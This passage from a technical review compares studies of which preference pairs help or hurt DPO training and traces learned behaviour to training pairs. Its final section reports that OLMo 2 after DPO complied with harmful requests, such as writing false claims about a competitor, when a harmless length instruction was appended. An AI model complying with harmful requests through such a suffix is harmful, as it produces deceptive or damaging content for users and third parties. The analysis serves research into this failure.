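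With DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, training on the selected tenth of the data beat training on all of it in seven of eight comparisons (two win rates on each of four datasets). The exception was the length-controlled win rate on UltraFeedback, at 18.41% against 18.44% for the full data. A random tenth also beat the full data in four of the eight comparisons, so some of the advantage comes from training on less data, regardless of which pairs are kept. The selected tenth beat the random tenth in all eight, by between 0.8 and 2.0 points.

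Those leads are small for AlpacaEval 2. Pang and colleagues list standard errors of 0.4 to 1.8 points for scores on this benchmark, so none of the leads would be convincing alone. A real effect is more likely because all eight are in the same direction, although the two win rates on each dataset are not independent, since they come from the same answers.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models with two billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They report that the selected tenth beats the full data "in over 67.5% of cases", which is hard to reconcile with their tables. The selected tenth scores higher in 11 of 20 reward-model comparisons, or 18 of 28 (64%) with the DPO results included. Its overall RewardBench score is higher than with the full data on only one of the four datasets, though it is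 higher than with a random tenth on all of them. Its reasoning score is lower than with the full data on all four, and on Skywork it is 61.4%, compared with 83.5%.

### The argument from the pair weight

Qi and colleagues justify their selection by arguing that the pair weight peaks at one half, when the gap is zero. This is true only if negative gaps are excluded, because the weight keeps rising toward 1 as the gap falls below zero. But their rule selects the pairs with the most negative gaps first. If the scoring model ranks more than a tenth of the pairs wrongly, which seems likely for noisy data, every selected pair has a negative gap and the argument doesn't apply to any of them.

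They also argue that pairs with a gap of zero carry the most information, because the entropy of the predicted preference is highest there. But entropy is symmetric around zero, so a gap of −5 has the same low entropy as a gap of +5. By this argument, the pairs they rank highest could be among the least informative.

The argument also relies on gaps measured by the scoring model, but the pair weights depend on the model being trained, so the selected pairs have no extra weight at the first step. The selection may still work, but if it does, it must be for another reason.

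Another result suggests that the very hardest pairs are a problem. When Qi and colleagues trained on only the hardest 5% of pairs in SHP, the overall RewardBench score was 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10%, 71.1% for the hardest 15% and 70.1% for all the data. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough for a score of 73.3%. The hardest 5% probably contains many misleading pairs, and the next 5% dilutes them.

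### Negative margins are worse than small ones

Deng and colleagues separately tested pairs with near-zero margins and pairs with strongly negative margins. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and UltraFeedback. They computed the margins with another copy of the same model, trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. Beta was 0.5 for TL;DR and 0.1 for the other two. The table gives the win rates as judged by GPT-4.

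| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 2,000 with the largest positive margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| 2,000 with margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| 2,000 with the most negative margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with margins near zero worked slightly worse than training on random pairs on every dataset, while training on pairs with very negative margins worked far worse. Yet the strongly negative pairs were not hard to learn. The training loss fell about as quickly on them as on pairs with large positive margins, but stayed high on the near-zero pairs. This suggests that the strongly negative pairs teach a consistent preference opposite to the judge's, while the near-zero pairs seem to provide weak or conflicting signals.

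Large margins weren't always best either. On TL;DR, the pairs with the largest margins did worse than random ones. Deng and colleagues therefore combine margins with the score gaps from a reward model. They convert each measure into a probability that the label is right, with 0 for any value of −2 or below, and combine the two probabilities with

P = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

If both probabilities are 0.8, the combined value is 0.94. If they are 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.79, and if either is 0 while the other is below 1, it is 0. So a pair needs reasonable support from both measures. Training on the 2,000 pairs with the highest combined values gave win rates of 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7% on the three datasets.

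The stated reason for selecting large margins is that noisy labels shrink the reward differences the model learns. In the extreme case where labels are coin flips, the best-fitting reward difference is zero for every pair. Pairs with large measured gaps are less likely to be mislabelled. Their gaps also tend to be overestimates, because noise that favours the chosen answer makes a pair more likely to pass the cutoff. Training on these pairs therefore exaggerates the preferences, which offsets the shrinkage. The argument does not determine how large the offset should be, and too large an offset could be as bad as too small a one.

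Llama 3 8B models trained on a tenth of the data, selected in this way, outperformed those trained on the full data in all four settings tested. Their raw win rates were 3.6 to 4.0 points higher, and their length-controlled win rates were 1.4 to 4.1 points higher.

### Clear labels that the model has not learned

Huang and colleagues look for pairs that have both a large score gap and a small margin. Their measure, called alignment potential, is the distance from the model's current margin to the target gap set by the reward model. A pair ranks high if the reward model scores one answer much higher than the other and the language model has not yet separated them. Pairs that the language model has already learned rank low, and so do pairs with nearly equal reward scores.

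A reward model's confident mistakes can also look like clear pairs that the model being trained has yet to learn. Taking absolute values gives some protection. In the earlier example about Zulu soldiers, the two models favoured opposite answers, by 6.2 and 5.5 points. The absolute values differ by only 0.7, so the pair ranks low, whereas signed values would differ by 11.7 and put it near the top. Huang and colleagues report that their selection method beat existing measures across several models and training objectives. If that is right, part of the disagreement over hard pairs comes from using a single number to represent both how clear a label is and how much the model still has to learn.

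### Small score gaps under a different loss

Pang and colleagues define a hard pair by the gap between the ratings that came with the dataset. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by this gap, took 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on them with DPO. Win rates fell as the gaps got smaller.

They also trained on pairs whose two answers had identical ratings, so the labels carried no information from the judge. After training on 2,000 such pairs, Llama's raw win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both answers had high ratings and to 7.6% when both had low ones. But the same kind of training raised Mistral's win rate slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9%, respectively.

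MixDPO keeps the hard pairs but uses a different loss for them. It trains with DPO on the pairs whose gap is at least 0.5, in order from easy to hard, and then with SFT on the chosen answers of the remaining 7,387 pairs. With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO, and a raw win rate of 36.7%, compared with 16.8%. With Mistral, it beat DPO by about 2 points on each measure. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, MixDPO scored lower than DPO with Llama, at 16.6% compared with 20.4%.

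The benefit depends heavily on which pairs get the SFT loss. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5, where about half the pairs get SFT, cut it to 3.8%. Pang and colleagues also swapped the hardest tenth of pairs with the next hardest tenth, so that DPO ended on the hardest pairs and SFT used slightly easier ones. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%, below that of ordinary DPO, so ending training with an SFT stage does not alone produce the gain.

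Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from small-gap pairs to likelihood displacement, but their comparison gives this explanation little support. When they removed the 10% of pairs most likely to cause displacement, according to their CHES scores, the length-controlled win rate fell to 8.1%. When they removed half the pairs, it fell to 6.2%. If displacement were the main problem, removing these pairs should have helped, unless CHES predicts displacement poorly in this dataset. Arbitrary labels could explain the harm just as well, since SFT on the chosen answer doesn't require it to be better than the rejected one.

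### Easy pairs first

The evidence is mixed on whether curriculum learning, or training from easy to hard, helps preference training. Gao and colleagues found that easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so most of their gain came from leaving out the hard ones. Pang and colleagues report that sorting alone improved on ordinary DPO with the same pairs. But their DPO baseline is a model released by the SimPO team, so differences in tuning may account for some of the gain.

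Sorting pairs from easy to hard can also reduce the influence of the hard pairs if the learning rate falls during training. Pang and colleagues use a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly. If the rate starts at its peak and falls to zero over a single epoch, the second half of the pairs receives only about 18% of the total learning rate and the last tenth less than 0.2%, so a sorted run nearly drops its hardest pairs. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to hold the learning rate constant or compare the run with one that goes from hard to easy.

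### The studies side by side

All four groups trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, so their results can be roughly compared. The last column gives the change from DPO on the full data, in percentage points.

| Study | What makes a pair hard | Training pairs | Beta | Judge | Length-controlled / raw change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | High loss under models trained on the other half | Easiest 50% | 0.01 | GPT-4 Turbo | +6.7 / +9.8 |
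| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative margin under an outside model | Hardest 10% | Not stated | GPT-4o | 0.0 / +2.7 |
| Deng and colleagues | Small margin or small score gap | Easiest 10% | 0.1 | GPT-4 | +2.2 / +3.8 |
| Pang and colleagues | Rating gap below 0.5 | All, with SFT on the hardest 12% | 0.01 | GPT-4.1 | +5.1 / +19.9 |

On this dataset, the results conflict less than the recommendations do. With length control, the hardest tenth did about as well as the full data, and a random tenth did nearly as well, at 17.5% against 18.4%. Qi and colleagues' result shows that their hard pairs are not harmful in their setting, but it is weak evidence that those pairs are especially valuable.

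Qi and colleagues report that their selection method outperforms SDPO, a method they attribute to Gao and colleagues. However, they describe SDPO as choosing pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works. They also gave every method 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues recommend 50%. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of the two published methods is better.

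### What could explain the conflict

The results of Deng et al. and Qi et al. disagree most sharply. Both studies ranked UltraFeedback pairs by signed margin and trained on pairs from the bottom of the ranking. Compared with random selection, the result was 46 points worse in Deng et al. and slightly better in Qi et al.

A plausible reason for the difference is that the studies computed margins with different kinds of models. Deng and colleagues used a model trained on a sample of the same dataset, so a very negative margin meant that a pair contradicted the preferences in the rest of the data. Qi and colleagues used a scoring model that had learned its preferences from other data. In their case, a very negative margin may only mean that the dataset's labels favor a style the scoring model learned to avoid, and training on such pairs could still teach the preferences that the labels were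 meant to capture. Qi and colleagues got similar RewardBench scores, from 74.9% to 75.9%, with three different scoring models, but all three had learned their preferences from other data.

This difference matters for Gao and colleagues too, because their scoring models also learned from the dataset itself. Suppose a judge usually rewards cheerful answers, including some wrong ones. Models trained on half the data learn to score cheerful answers higher, so the minority of pairs in which a plain, correct answer won have a high validation loss. Dropping those pairs would strengthen the judge's bias in the remaining data. An outside model that scores plain answers higher would rank the same pairs as easy.

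Labelling errors probably cause some of the harm. Gao and colleagues saw a larger drop from hard pairs on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain them, than on the cleaner Argilla data. But the two datasets also differ in size and content, and no group systematically checked the labels of its hard pairs.

Model size explains less of the conflict, even if Gao and colleagues are right that larger models can use harder pairs. Three of the groups trained Llama models of the same size on UltraFeedback with DPO and still reached different conclusions. Qi and colleagues trained reward models with only two billion parameters, fewer than any model in the capacity test, and these did better with the hardest tenth of the pairs than with a random tenth. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, because scoring answers may require less capacity than writing them.

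The amount of data matters more in some settings than others. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a random tenth of UltraFeedback came within a percentage point of the full data on length-controlled win rate. In Deng and colleagues' experiments with a Llama 3 SFT model, a random tenth reached 12.3%, compared with 17.3% for the full data. When a random subset does about as well as the full data, beating the full data is little evidence that the selection method helped, so the random subset is the more informative baseline.

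Evaluation adds further uncertainty. Pang and colleagues tested a released Llama-3-8B DPO model, apparently the one whose published scores Gao and colleagues used. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, its length-controlled win rate was 9.4%, about half the published 18.2%. When they tested Selective DPO on Llama-3-8B, its raw win rate was again much higher than DPO's (30.4% against 16.8%), but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower (8.9% against 9.4%). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses, so some of its advantage may come from length, depending on the judge.

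Selective DPO did far worse in another test by Pang and colleagues. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had extensive post-training, its raw win rate was 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for DPO. A score that low suggests that training broke the model, so it is probably weak evidence about the value of easy pairs. The failure may be related to the breakdown that Deng and colleagues saw with the same beta and pairs with large gaps.

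### A comparison that would separate the explanations

An experiment could settle much of this with one dataset and one training recipe. Researchers would score every pair in UltraFeedback twice, once with models trained on other parts of the dataset and once with an outside model. They would then group the pairs by whether each scorer gives them a clearly positive, near-zero or clearly negative margin, and have people recheck the labels in every group. Finally, they would train small and large models from one family on sets of equal size from each group, with similar answer lengths, and on random sets of the same size.

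The most useful comparison would be between correctly labelled and mislabelled pairs with equally negative margins. If only the mislabelled pairs harm training, the problem is label quality. If the correctly labelled pairs also harm a small model but help a large one, Gao and colleagues are right about capacity. If the results depend mainly on which model computed the margins, the conflicting recommendations are about different pairs.

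Repeating the runs at betas of 0.01 and 0.1 would show whether harm grows as the pair weights become more unequal, provided the learning rate is tuned for each beta and the weights are recorded. The evaluation should include tasks with checkable answers as well as chat benchmarks, because a win rate on chat prompts could miss drops in mathematics or reasoning. Leaving out hard pairs lowered Mistral's score on mathematics, and training only on hard pairs lowered the reward models' scores on reasoning.

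## Losses that change how much hard or mislabelled pairs count

DPO computes a pair's weight from its margin alone. At a margin of −2, a mislabelled pair gets the same weight, 0.88, as a correctly labelled pair the model hasn't learned yet. This large weight helps when the label is correct but does harm when it is wrong. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) points out that mislabelled pairs are likely to be among those that get DPO's strongest updates.

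Researchers disagree about what to do with wrongly ordered pairs. Fan and colleagues call them the most problematic samples in the data, while Deng, Feng and Lei (2026) describe them in *AMaPO* as the ones where learning matters most.

### How wrong labels collect among the heaviest pairs

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. The truly better answer is the more detailed one in 900 of them and the shorter one in the other 100, the exceptions. Suppose also that 10% of the labels have been flipped at random, 90 on ordinary pairs and 10 on exceptions.

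The model first learns the rule that the more detailed response wins. It then ranks 180 pairs against their labels: 90 ordinary pairs with wrong labels and 90 exceptions with right ones. If the rule gives every pair a margin of either a or −a, all 180 have the same weight. The rule stops getting stronger when 820 · σ(−a) = 180 · σ(a), at a margin of about 1.5. Later the model finds another feature that identifies the exceptions. The correctly labelled exceptions then move to positive margins and the mislabelled ones to negative margins.

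| What the model has learned | Pairs with negative margins | Mislabelled share of those pairs | Mislabelled share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | none | 10% |
| The general rule | 180 | 50% | 26% |
| The rule and half the exceptions | 140 | 68% | 34% |
| The rule and all the exceptions | 100 | 100% | 50% |

So as the model improves, mislabelled pairs make up a larger share of the pairs with the most weight. In the last row, the margin is 2.2 for correct pairs and −2.2 for mislabelled ones, so each mislabelled pair has nine times the weight of a correct one (0.9 against 0.1).

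When a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, the model still prefers the right answer, by a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε). At that margin, the gradients from correctly labelled and mislabelled pairs cancel, as they do when raters disagree about a single pair. Problems arise when the model can also memorise individual pairs, because memorising the mislabelled ones lowers the loss fastest.

### Label smoothing and noise correction

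Label smoothing treats every label as right with probability 1 − ε. The loss on a pair is 1 − ε times the ordinary loss plus ε times the loss with the answers swapped, which gives a weight of

(1 − ε) · σ(−m) − ε · σ(m) = σ(−m) − ε

With smoothing at ε = 0.1, a pair's weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and turns negative above it, so training stops increasing the margin of a memorised pair. But smoothing subtracts the same amount from every weight, which raises the hard pairs' share of the total. A pair with a margin of −2 has 7 times the weight of a pair at +2 under DPO, and 41 times under smoothing.

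Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss instead of adding it, and divide the result by 1 − 2ε. The weight becomes

σ(−m) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

This also increases the weight of mislabelled pairs, but on average the net push is the same as DPO would get from clean labels. Take 100 similar pairs with 10 wrong labels and a margin of 2.2 in favour of the truly better answer. The 90 correct labels have a weight of 0.225 each, so they push towards the better answer with a total of 20.25. The 10 wrong labels have a weight of 1.025 each, so they push towards the worse one with a total of 10.25. The difference is 10, which is the push DPO would get from 100 clean labels at this margin.

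To test the method, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had a GPT-2 model continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with noise correction, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. The algebra predicts this order. With 40% of labels flipped, the opposing updates from correct and flipped pairs balance at a margin of 0.41 under DPO and 0.08 under smoothing, while noise correction restores the clean target. Smoothing did help when they used it to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, raising the final mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87, but noise correction again did better, at 0.94.

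At a flip rate of 40%, the correction adds 2 to every weight, so all the weights lie between 2 and 3. The winning method in this experiment therefore had little of DPO's emphasis on hard pairs. The result is encouraging for nearly equal weights, but it comes from a task where a single feature, positive sentiment, decides every label. The correction also keeps each pair's weight positive at any margin, so repeated passes over the data keep raising the margins of mislabelled pairs too.

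The theory assumes that flips are random and that the developer knows their rate, ε. In practice, developers would choose ε by trying several values on held-out data. A judge that prefers cheerful answers makes errors that all favour such answers, and a single flip rate can't describe that pattern. Deliberately chosen wrong labels can also do more damage than the same number of random ones. Even when the assumptions hold, matching clean-label performance takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, according to the paper's bound. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

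### Lower targets for near-ties

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats ambiguous pairs as the main source of noise. Its method, γ-PO, starts from a loss with a fixed target margin, such as SimPO, and gives each pair its own target. A pair's weight is σ(target − reward difference), so lowering its target reduces its weight. γ-PO lowers the target for pairs with small reward differences and raises it for pairs with large ones, while a penalty keeps the targets from spreading too far apart. If the fixed target is 1, an ambiguous pair with a difference of 0 has a weight of 0.73, and lowering its target to 0.5 reduces the weight to 0.62. A clear pair with a difference of 3 has a weight of 0.12, and raising its target to 1.5 increases the weight to 0.18.

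The method has almost no effect on strongly misranked pairs. The penalty treats the targets as shares of a total, so they can't go below zero. A pair with a reward difference of −5 keeps a weight of 0.99 even when its target is zero. That may not matter much if such pairs are rare. Sun and colleagues found that 80% of the reward differences lay between −0.37 and 0.84 for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback under SimPO.

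The γ-PO paper also argues that its method amounts to label smoothing with a separate rate for each pair. The approximation behind this holds only when the change in target is much smaller than the reward difference, so it fails for the near-ties that the method is meant to soften. The smoothing rate also has the wrong sign for ambiguous pairs with a positive reward difference, because the formula makes the rate positive only when the target goes up, and γ-PO lowers the target for these pairs.

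Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.3% to 31.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The gains were 1.1 points for Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and 5.7 for Qwen 2.5. The reported standard errors for raw win rates are about 1.4 to 1.5 points, so only the Qwen result is convincing by itself. The γ-PO paper also includes a baseline labelled rDPO, the usual name for noise-corrected DPO, but the printed formula is label smoothing. If the experiments used that formula, label smoothing beat DPO by 0.4 to 1.8 points in length-controlled win rate.

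Houliston and colleagues try to measure uncertainty directly, by how much several reward models disagree about an answer. In the simplest version, the weight becomes σ(−m − (u − u′)), where u and u′ are the uncertainties of the chosen and rejected answers. If the two uncertainties are equal, they cancel, so the most ambiguous pairs may get no reduction in weight. Their preferred version avoids this by multiplying each answer's implicit reward by a factor that grows with that answer's uncertainty. They report better results than DPO, but they used GPT-2 Medium, which is very small by current standards.

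### Amplifying small gaps with a reward model

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, makes the opposite bet about near-ties: they are the informative pairs, and training should exaggerate them. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the same preference data. Let s be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. MADPO multiplies the usual pair weight by

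σ(c · s) / σ(s)

where c is above 1 when s is close to zero and below 1 when s is far from zero in either direction. If s is at or below a negative cutoff, the factor is simply 1.

MADPO amplifies a weak preference mainly by reducing the weight of labels that contradict it, so describing it as amplifying hard pairs is a little misleading. With c = 4, a pair with a score gap of 1 gets a factor of 1.34, and no pair with a positive gap can get a factor of 2. A pair with a gap of −1 gets a factor of 0.07. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 1 means that about 73 labels in 100 should favour one answer and 27 the other. After the weighting, the labels count as if the split were 98 to 2.

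This is sensible if the reward model is right about close cases, but risky if it has picked up a bias. In one of Rho's experiments the cutoff was at −7, so a pair with a gap of −8 would keep its full DPO weight even though it is very likely mislabelled, while a pair at −1 would lose most of its weight. Rho put the cutoff there for stability, because the factor would otherwise become enormous for large negative gaps. In that experiment Rho inverted the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all with large gaps, and MADPO's gradients stayed about as stable as DPO's. The experiment did not measure the quality of the resulting model.

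On summaries of Reddit posts, a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained with MADPO beat the DPO version by 31 to 35 points (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses), depending on the sampling temperature. Most of the gain came from the weighting of small gaps. With that weighting alone, the model led the untuned model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. These effects are large, but they come from one model and one dataset. Rho did not test whether simply deleting the pairs with small negative gaps would do as well.

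### Turning down the pairs that the model ranks wrongly

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reduce the weight of wrongly ranked pairs whatever the reason for the ranking. They multiply the DPO loss by p^k, where p = σ(m) is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the label. The weight becomes

σ(−m) · p^k · (1 + k · log p)

FocalPO describes its loss as shifting focus toward pairs that the model already ranks correctly, with the largest weights near a margin of zero. At the paper's setting of k = 0.05, the formula shifts the focus much less than that. The weight is largest at a margin of about −2.2, and a pair at −2 still has six times the weight of a pair at +2.

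| Loss | Weight at m = −2 | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = +2 | Weight at −2 divided by weight at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 41 |
| Noise correction, ε = 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| FocalPO, k = 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| Reverse version of FocalPO | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 36 |

The last row is a loss that Liu, Yu and colleagues built for comparison. It multiplies the DPO loss by 1 − p and so favours wrongly ranked pairs. It did worse than DPO, while FocalPO did better, which they take as evidence for concentrating on correctly ranked pairs. But the comparison is uneven, because FocalPO barely changes the ratio in the last column and the other loss multiplies it by five. It shows that a large shift toward wrongly ranked pairs hurt, but not that a shift away from them helps.

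With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FocalPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% and the raw win rate from 47.5% to 49.8%. With Mistral-7B, the gains were 1.9 and 1.5 points. The 6.5-point gain with Llama is surprisingly large for such a small change in the pair weights, and I would want to see it repeated over several training runs before crediting it to that change.

### Does a high weight correct a wrongly ranked pair?

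Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher raw probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. They also trained three models with DPO. At their lowest validation loss, these models had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

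This is difficult because of what Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability c higher than the chosen one, the trained model reverses that order only when the pair's margin reaches βc. With β = 0.1 and c = 50, the margin must reach 5, and by then the pair's weight has fallen to 0.007.

Chen and colleagues show that even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order, because a pair's margin stops growing once it matches the split in the raters' votes. With 70% of raters in favour and beta at 0.1, training moves the log-probability difference by only 8.5, so a pair that starts out wrong by more than that stays wrong. Real models do far worse than this ideal. Zephyr-7B, a DPO model, ranked 42% of pairs correctly, against 99% for the ideal at a middling value of beta. Answer length explains part of the shortfall,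 since the figures were 54% and 98% with per-token averages.

FocalPO and AMaPO both start from this result but draw opposite conclusions. In FocalPO, Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that DPO emphasises wrongly ranked pairs and still fails to correct them, so training should spend less effort on them. But Chen and colleagues ranked pairs by raw probability, while DPO weights them by their margin relative to the reference model. The wrongly ranked pairs therefore start with no extra weight and can lose weight before their order changes, so the result is little evidence about whether keeping their weight high would correct them.

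Deng, Feng and Lei blame the fading weight, arguing that DPO keeps training on some pairs that the model already ranks correctly and reduces its training on others that are still in the wrong order. Their method, AMaPO, drops the reference model, as SimPO does, and sets a target for each pair by comparing its reward difference with the batch average. Pairs above a positive average get a target of zero, while those below it get a target of at least beta, which rises exponentially the further below the average they are.

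With beta at 3, the setting that worked best, the weight changes sharply at the batch average. If the average is 0.5, a pair just above it has a weight of about 0.38 and a pair just below it has a weight of about 0.92. The design assumes that a pair below average is correctly labelled and needs more training, but the formula doesn't distinguish such a pair from a mislabelled one.

The results give the idea some support. On RM-Bench, a test of fine distinctions between answers, the hard cases are those in which the better answer has the worse style. Mistral-7B ranked 18.7% of them correctly after DPO, 23.5% after SimPO and 25.4% after AMaPO. Most of the improvement came with SimPO, which has no adaptive targets. All three models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they still usually favoured the answer with the better style. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 base model had a length-controlled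 win rate of 26.4% with AMaPO, compared with 22.0% with SimPO. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3, removing the adaptive scaling raised the win rate slightly, from 46.1% to 47.2%, although the score on a second benchmark fell.

Better ranking also does not always mean better answers. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training, but once the model had moved far from its starting point, win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between two ways of setting targets from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. One version got better at telling good answers from bad ones in its own domain but wrote worse answers. The other, which picked its comparisons at random, wrote better answers than DPO with fixed or score-based targets.

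## Tracing a learned behaviour back to the pairs behind it

Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. The ideal test for one pair would be to retrain the model without that pair and compare the two models. The DPO data for OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, contain 378,341 pairs, so testing each one would take as many extra training runs. Researchers instead rank the pairs by a score that takes less compute to calculate, remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain once.

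### Three ways to score a pair

The simplest score is gradient similarity. Let u be the gradient of some measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. A pair's score is then

σ(−m) · u·d

where σ(−m) is the pair weight and d is the gradient difference. Apart from the learning rate, this is the pair's one-step effect on the behaviour. A set of example pairs can also define the behaviour, as in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In that case, u is the average of those pairs' own weighted gradient differences.

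This score is computed at a single point in training, so a pair that the model has already learned scores close to zero, even if it changed the model a lot earlier. Averaging the scores from several checkpoints, as the LESS method does, partly fixes this. Dividing the score by the lengths of both vectors gives a cosine, which doesn't depend on the pair weight because the weight only changes the length of the pair's gradient.

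Gradient similarity also ignores how the rest of the data would respond if a pair were gone. Influence functions account for this with H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss:

σ(−m) · uᵀH⁻¹d

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 1, and u = (1, 1). Two pairs with equal weights, the first with d = (1, 0) and the second with d = (0, 1), have the same gradient similarity. The influence function scores the first pair only a tenth as high as the second, because the other data strongly constrain the high-curvature parameter and removing the pair would hardly move it.

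The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing the pair changes the parameters only slightly. A one-epoch DPO run hasn't reached a minimum, and on separable data the loss may not have one. H is also far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which turns the influence function back into gradient similarity. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found that gradient similarity was better at finding helpful examples for reward models but possibly worse at finding harmful ones, though it tested only one small dataset.

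Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, avoid gradients and compare activations, the internal vectors that a model computes at each layer. They take a prompt that the model answers differently before and after DPO, feed both answers to the pre-DPO model, and average the activations over each answer's tokens. They do the same for the two answers in each training pair. This gives two vectors:

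v = average activation for the new answer − average activation for the old answer

w = average activation for the chosen answer − average activation for the rejected answer

The pair's score is the cosine between v and w. It is high when the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in the same way that the new behaviour differs from the old.

The activation score leaves out more of the training process than a gradient does. It ignores the pair weight and the gradient's length, so a pair that hardly moved the model can still score highly. It also assumes that the behaviour corresponds roughly to one direction in the activations. But it needs only forward passes, which take much less compute than gradients. When Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, exact gradient similarity took almost ten hours on one GPU, while a substitute that used only forward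 passes took five minutes.

All these scores depend on the examples that define the behaviour. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) gives the example of length bias, where a validation set that favours concise answers and leaves out long ones can help find the training pairs that lead a model to prefer longer answers.

### How concentrated influence is

The main measurements of how concentrated influence is among training examples come from pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scanned more than five million training sequences and found that a small share of them accounted for a disproportionate part of the total positive influence on a model's output. For most outputs, the 500 highest influence scores followed a power law, with a few sequences scoring far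 above the rest. Still, the outputs seemed to come from the combined contributions of many examples rather than a handful.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which the top 5% of documents accounted for 20% of the positive influence. That is four times an even share, but the other 95% still accounted for 80%. These percentages may be misleading, because negative influence from other documents may cancel much of the positive influence.

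Influence could be more or less concentrated in preference data, since it has far fewer examples and each one contrasts two answers. Zhang and colleagues studied a related question, whether a pair's influence correlates with its hardness. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and scored each pair by its gradient similarity to 3,000 held-out pairs. Pairs with larger margins had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.67 for the Llama model.

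Pair weights alone would produce the opposite result, because easy pairs have small weights. The likely explanation is that the gradients of easy pairs agree with the held-out preferences, while those of hard pairs agree less or oppose them. Hard pairs can still have a large influence, since a strongly negative score also indicates a large effect. The correlation means only that their influence tends to be less helpful by this measure.

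Zhang and colleagues then continued DPO on a third of the pairs at a time, and the middle third worked best. Training on the lowest-scoring third raised the loss on 300 test pairs and pushed their average margin below zero. With the highest-scoring third, the average margin kept growing, but the test loss fell and then rose, which they interpret as overfitting to a narrow set of preferences.

### How OLMo 2 learned to comply

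Xiao and Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had introduced on purpose. To build OLMo 2's preference data, Ai2 collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and a random answer from the rest became the rejected one.

After SFT, the seven-billion-parameter model refused nearly all the harmful requests in Xiao and Aranguri's tests. After DPO, it still refused them in their plain form, but it sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction about length or format. The DPO model refused all 100 times it was asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95 times out of 100 when "(no more than 50 words)" was added. The effect was much weaker for most prompts. Across 120 requests of this form from real users, with 100 responses each,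 7.63% of responses were harmful. The rate for the 32-billion-parameter model was 25%.

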